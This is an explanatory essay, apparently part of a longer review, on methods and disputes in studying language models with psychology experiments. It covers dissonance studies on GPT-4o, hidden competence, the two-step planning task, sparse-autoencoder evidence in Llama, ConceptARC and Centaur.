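The gap between favourable and hostile essays had an effect size (d) of 3.23 without a choice and 4.18 with one. The effect of choice was large for favourable essays (0.98) and small for hostile ones (0.25). Most of the change came from writing the essay at all, and the apparent choice widened the gap by about 30%.

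Lehr and colleagues called these effects enormous by human standards, but the comparison is shaky. In a study of people, the spread includes real differences of opinion between individuals. Repeated runs of one model probably vary much less, and a small spread inflates d. The shifts were still big on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a favourable essay than after choosing a hostile one, and his impact on Russia two points higher, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025). Lehr and colleagues also found the effect with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

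They accepted that the essay might influence the ratings just by being in the context window, the text a model takes into account when it generates the next token. Favourable text tends to lead to more favourable text. But they argued that this should happen whether or not the model had a choice. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the quality of the essays, and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect. They concluded that GPT-4o showed an analog of human selfhood.

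Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that the context window cannot be a rival explanation, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on the window, which also contains the words offering a choice. They repeated the first study three times, sometimes supplying the essay themselves instead of having GPT-4o write it. The ratings followed the essay in every case.

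The critics' accusation was anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits or mental processes to something without sufficient evidence. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic language was common and increasing in work on language models. They think it is often useful, but warn that its assumptions can narrow research.

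Lehr and colleagues rejected the criticism in their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025). They had claimed that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they offered new data that they said invalidated their critics' evidence. Denying that they claimed sentience answers only part of the criticism, because a claim of mimicry still needs evidence that the model is mimicking dissonance and not something simpler.

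Cummins and colleagues showed that an essay can change GPT-4o's ratings even if GPT-4o didn't write it, which undermines a dissonance explanation of the first study. But they never varied choice, so their experiments don't test the main finding of the second study. The results of Lehr and colleagues can't be explained only by whether the essay was favourable or hostile, and the essay's quality is an unlikely explanation. But the results don't show that choice was the cause, because the prompts also differed in politeness and in the reasons they gave. Given how sensitive language models have proved to changes in prompts in other studies, any of these differences might matter.

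GPT-4o may also have recognized the experiment. The wording was typical of dissonance studies, which appear in most psychology textbooks, and the textbook result is that attitudes change more when people have a choice.

That result may not hold for people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a test of the classic experiment with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote in favour of a tuition increase became more favourable to it, but those given a choice about writing changed their views no more than those given none. If this holds up, GPT-4o behaved more like the participants described in textbooks than like those in the largest recent study. This is consistent with GPT-4o having learned the expected result from text, but doesn't prove it.

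### When the test hides an ability

A test designed for people can also make a model look less able than it is. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it shows under the demands of a particular test. A student may know the material but panic and do badly on an exam, or cheat and do well without knowing it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction, questioning a model's successes but taking its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf consider this a form of anthropocentric bias, which means judging a machine unfairly by treating the human way of doing a task as the only real one.

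One of their examples concerns long sentences with clauses nested inside one another. An earlier study had found that people were better than language models at matching the verbs to their subjects. But the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, and the models only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen, later a co-author of the 2024 review, gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

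Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured this kind of effect directly. They tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models had to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Hu and Frank put the question in two ways:

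- They showed the model both sentences and asked it to answer 1 or 2 for the more grammatical one, repeating the question with the order swapped.
- They asked nothing, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences.

The models generally did better when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of sentences than when they asked for a judgement. Some of the smaller models were barely above chance when asked, yet they gave the grammatical sentences higher probabilities. To give a judgement, a model must understand the instruction and connect its answer to a number, and neither is part of knowing that "that chairs" is wrong.

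The gap was usually wider in smaller models. Hu and Frank found the same pattern for predicting words and solving analogies, but not clearly for puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. The models they tested hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which probably made explicit questions unusually hard. Such questions should be less of a problem for the largest current models, but researchers can't always check, because the method requires probabilities that companies often withhold.

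Other demands affect stronger models. Millière and Rathkopf mention limits on how much a model can write before it answers. Such a limit may make a model fail a problem it could otherwise solve, as the ten-token cap may have done in Stevenson and colleagues' analogy study. The 2024 article *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* raises the possibility that GPT models could work out what people think but did not do so spontaneously when a situation was uncertain.

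Researchers could excuse any failure by blaming a hidden demand. Millière and Rathkopf find it plausible that trouble with counting explained the models' poor results with shuffled alphabets, but when Stevenson and colleagues tested counting separately, they found that it couldn't fully explain Claude 3.5's results. Researchers who blame a demand should therefore test it separately, as Hu and Frank did.

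Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if it solves a problem differently from people. A model that had learned a general method for addition would be competent at it even if no person adds that way, whereas one that had memorized a huge table of sums would not, because it would fail on sums outside the table. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, the only clear examples of thinking with language, but they object to making resemblance to people a condition of having an ability.

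## Can behaviour show how a model works?

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. One calculator might work out 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens while another looks it up in a stored table, and both display 56. Shiffrin and Mitchell wanted to know why GPT-3 got some problems right and others wrong, which requires finding out what process produced its answers. Psychologists try to identify a process from behaviour alone by setting up a situation in which the possible processes would lead to different behaviour. Timing the two calculators on larger numbers might be enough to tell them apart.

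### Habit or planning?

The two-step task, one of the four generated tasks in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, is meant to create such a situation. In each round, the player chooses to fly a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet with probability 0.7 and otherwise lands on the other one. The player then trades with one of two local aliens and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of providing treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

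Suppose the player chooses the ship to X, lands on Y by the rare route and finds treasure. A habit-like learner, which psychologists call "model-free", strengthens whatever choice came before a reward, so it tends to choose the ship to X again. A planner, or "model-based" learner, raises its estimate of planet Y and then works out which ship is more likely to get there. If V(X) and V(Y) are its estimates of the two planets, it values the ships as follows:

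ship to X = 0.7 V(X) + 0.3 V(Y)

ship to Y = 0.3 V(X) + 0.7 V(Y)

If both estimates start at 0.5 and the treasure raises V(Y) to 0.6, the ship to X is worth 0.53 and the ship to Y 0.57, so the planner switches. If it had found junk on Y and lowered V(Y) to 0.4, the values would be 0.47 and 0.43, and it would stay with the ship to X.

| What happened in the last round | Habit-like learner | Planner |
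|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual planet, junk | Switches | Switches |
| Other planet, treasure | Repeats | Switches |
| Other planet, junk | Switches | Repeats |

Only the rare trips distinguish the two learners. Both collect almost the same amount of treasure overall. When Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated both kinds of learner on this task in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), the habit-like one found a reward in 55.8% of rounds and the planner in 55.7%.

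Binz and Schulz had GPT-3 play 200 games of 20 rounds each. After finding treasure by the rare route, GPT-3 tended to switch ships, as a planner would. After finding junk by the rare route, it became more likely to choose the same ship again, though this effect was weaker. People usually mix habit and planning. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 had relied on a deliberate, model-based approach.

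### Simpler strategies that imitate planning

The conclusion holds only if habit and planning are the only possible explanations for the behaviour. Akam and colleagues had described two others years before anyone gave the task to a language model.

One is a fixed rule they called "reward-as-cue". The player goes to the planet where it just found treasure, or avoids the planet where it just found junk. A player who takes the ship to X, lands on Y and finds treasure will then choose the ship to Y, just as a planner would. But this player never considers where the ships are likely to land.

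The other strategy, "latent-state", keeps a running estimate of which planet is richer and always responds to that estimate in the same way. It doesn't look ahead either. With the 0.7 and 0.3 probabilities, the simulated reward-as-cue learner produced only a weak version of the planner's pattern, because it had to learn its rule from barely informative rewards. The latent-state learner's behaviour was very similar to the planner's.

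Akam and colleagues doubted that these strategies explain most of the results from people. Participants usually play only about 200 rounds, which gives them little chance to discover such rules, and the experimenters tell them how the task works. GPT-3 had even less chance to learn by trial and error, with 20 rounds in each game and no memory between games. But it may not have needed to learn the rule, because the options were a ship to planet X and a ship to planet Y. A model that named the planet where it had last found treasure would have appeared to plan.

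Researchers could check for the reward-as-cue rule because it depends only on the last round, while a planner's estimates also reflect earlier ones. But Binz and Schulz looked only at how the last round affected the next choice. The latent-state strategy is harder to rule out because it also uses earlier rounds. Akam and colleagues distinguished it from planning by fitting models of both strategies to very large sets of simulated choices, but the differences were small.

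A better solution is to change the task so that the usual and rare routes occasionally swap, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. After a swap, the ship to X mostly lands on Y, so a player who follows the fixed rule keeps going to the wrong planet, while a planner can learn the new routes and adjust. GPT-3's result is therefore evidence against simple habit, but not strong evidence of planning.

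### The case for studying behaviour

In their 2024 review, Hagendorff and colleagues argue that behavioural experiments are useful because users encounter a model's behaviour, so it is what people ultimately care about. Behaviour is also often too complex to predict from what researchers know about a network's internal workings. Many interesting abilities appear only in very large models, and an experiment is no harder to run on a large model than on a small one. Outside researchers can also test commercial models whose internal workings the companies keep secret.

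These are good reasons to study behaviour, but they don't show that behaviour reveals mechanism. To show that, Hagendorff and colleagues rely on controls, but researchers can only control for explanations they have thought of. Psychologists began using the two-step task in 2011, for example, but Akam and colleagues didn't publish their two imitations of planning until 2015.

Hagendorff and colleagues also see value in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal activations and weights to find out how it produces its output. Their definition of machine psychology excludes such work, but Schulz's group has done some of it.

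### Inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, while it learned from rewards. Binz and Schulz were among the authors. They were looking for a quantity called the temporal difference error, which measures how much better or worse things have turned out than a learner expected:

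δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner expects from taking action a in situation s. The reward it has just received is r, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For example, a learner expects 2 points from going left. It gets nothing immediately but reaches a place where one option is worth 5. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The learner then raises its estimate for going left by a fraction of the error. This is one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, and neuroscientists have found signals like this error in the brains of several species.

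Llama played a simplified two-step game. Going left always led to one place and going right always led to another. In either place, a second choice between left and right earned a reward. Because the game had no rare routes, it could not retest GPT-3's apparent planning. Llama often found the best sequence of choices within 30 rounds. A learning program that used temporal difference errors predicted Llama's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards.

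That is still behavioural evidence, so Demircan and colleagues also had to find the error signal inside the network. At each of its 80 layers, Llama represents a token as a list of 8,192 numbers. A single number usually helps to represent several unrelated things, so it means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the list from a set of features. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero at any one time, which makes each feature more likely to stand for something recognizable.

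Demircan and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each layer and compared its features with the errors calculated by the learning program. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with those errors. Its activation also jumped when the researchers unexpectedly changed the rewards or the routes.

A correlation doesn't show that Llama uses the feature. So before each choice, Demircan and colleagues replaced the activity in layer 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, after setting that feature to zero. Llama then did significantly worse, and its choices looked less like the learning program's. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same layer that had the lowest correlation with the error, which did not make Llama's choices less like the program's.

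The group found similar features in two other tasks. In one, Llama predicted the moves of simulated learners in a grid. In the other, which had no rewards, it predicted the next stop on a random walk around a network. Most stops had four equally likely successors, so accuracy could not go much above 25%. Switching off one feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3%, close to that limit, to 18.9%.

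The intervention is the most convincing part of the study. The control is less convincing, because switching off a feature unrelated to the task may have little effect on Llama anyway. A fairer control would have switched off a feature that was equally active but represented something else. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, that the match with the learning program was imperfect, and that they don't know how Llama computes the signal.

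The study partly answers Shiffrin and Mitchell's complaint. It identifies an internal signal that helps Llama succeed, and the researchers knew what to look for because psychologists and computer scientists had already developed a theory of learning from rewards. But it doesn't explain why models fail. A smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, performed at about chance on the two-step game, and the researchers set it aside to focus on the larger one. Checking whether the smaller model lacked the signal, or had it but didn't use it, would have addressed the complaint more directly.

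### Clever Hans and the demand for better experiments

Mitchell has continued to press for explanations, but she has not called for an end to psychological experiments on machines. Mitchell (2025), in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, drew on research on babies and animals, which cannot explain their reasoning either. Mitchell published the recommendations in *AI Magazine* in 2026 as six principles:

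1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other creatures and machines.
2. Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test material to see whether an ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanisms behind a good performance.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
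6. Analyse failures and take negative results seriously.

Her example for the second principle is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. An official investigation in 1904 found no trickery, and the horse could perform without its trainer. But the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small, involuntary changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping.

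Binz and Schulz told the same story in the discussion section of their GPT-3 article, and proposed studying language models as Pfungst had studied the horse. Both sides can fairly cite Pfungst's work. He worked out from behaviour alone how Hans produced the answers, so behaviour can sometimes reveal a mechanism. But he succeeded because he thought of the right alternative explanation and tested it, whereas the 1904 investigators had ruled out only deliberate cheating.

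In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes how long this process can take. A 2007 study reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helpful scenes, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. One of the original researchers responded with new experiments in 2015. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely test each other's explanations so persistently. The dispute over letter-string analogies is one of the exceptions.

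### Right answers, wrong rules

Mitchell's group tried to learn more about how models work by asking them to explain their answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models for the rule as well as the finished grid.

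In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties using the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This worked for all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour numbers were an arbitrary code for presenting the grids as text, and people never saw them because they were shown pictures.

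According to Mitchell's essay, the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of the grids they got right, and people did so for about 90%. The figure for people appears to leave out the roughly 19% of their correct grids for which Beger and colleagues could not classify the rule given, mostly because it was unclear or missing. Nearly all of the models' rules could be classified. If the unclassified answers are included, people demonstrably stated the intended rule for only about three-quarters of their correct grids, close to o3's 73%.

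It is unlikely that every unclear rule concealed a wrong idea, so people probably used the intended rules more often than the models. Beger and colleagues judged that about 7% of people's correct answers used an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 27% for o3 and Gemini and 19% for Claude. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and it might shrink if people had to work from the number codes, which nobody has tried.

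A model may state a rule that it didn't use to produce its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, but a model could produce a grid in some other way and then describe a rule that fits it. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Mitchell calls stated rules a first approximation to an explanation, which seems right.

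Some of the same researchers have since looked inside newer models. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A model that had found a puzzle's general rule and could apply it reliably should have solved all ten.

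Mondorf and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of different puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations even when their rules were quite different. The concepts the puzzles were meant to test, such as "inside and outside", had a weaker influence. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than the individual puzzles, though not quite the concepts the designers intended. Unlike Demircan and colleagues, who studied Llama, Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the representations to see whether the answers changed, so they can't say whether the model relies on them.

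### Does predicting people explain them?

Schulz's group has also used a language model to study people, which raises the problem of mechanism in another form. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared.

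In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur predicts people's choices by understanding the experiments. They changed the text it received in the four tasks on which it performed best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. When they left only the participants' past choices, it beat them on two. It did best with the full text, so it was using the instructions and descriptions to some extent.

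Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not truly understand instructions. The evidence from past choices supports the first claim, since people tend to repeat or alternate their answers in predictable ways. The instruction to answer J is a less convincing test of understanding, because Centaur was trained to predict what people would choose, and the participant in the text was plainly not following that instruction.

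Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. They value the collection of experiments, but point out that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of the mind should rule out some results. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but a model like Centaur could probably learn to predict such data if they existed.

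Binz and colleagues describe a model that predicts behaviour as a first step towards a unified theory, and offer Centaur as a tool for developing one. This claim is more modest than the one their critics attack, but it still leaves the behaviour unexplained. On the horizon task, for example, Centaur uses directed exploration about as much as people do, whereas GPT-3 showed no sign of it. But Centaur's training data included records of people playing the same task, so it may have learned to seek out information, or only to predict the choices of people who do.
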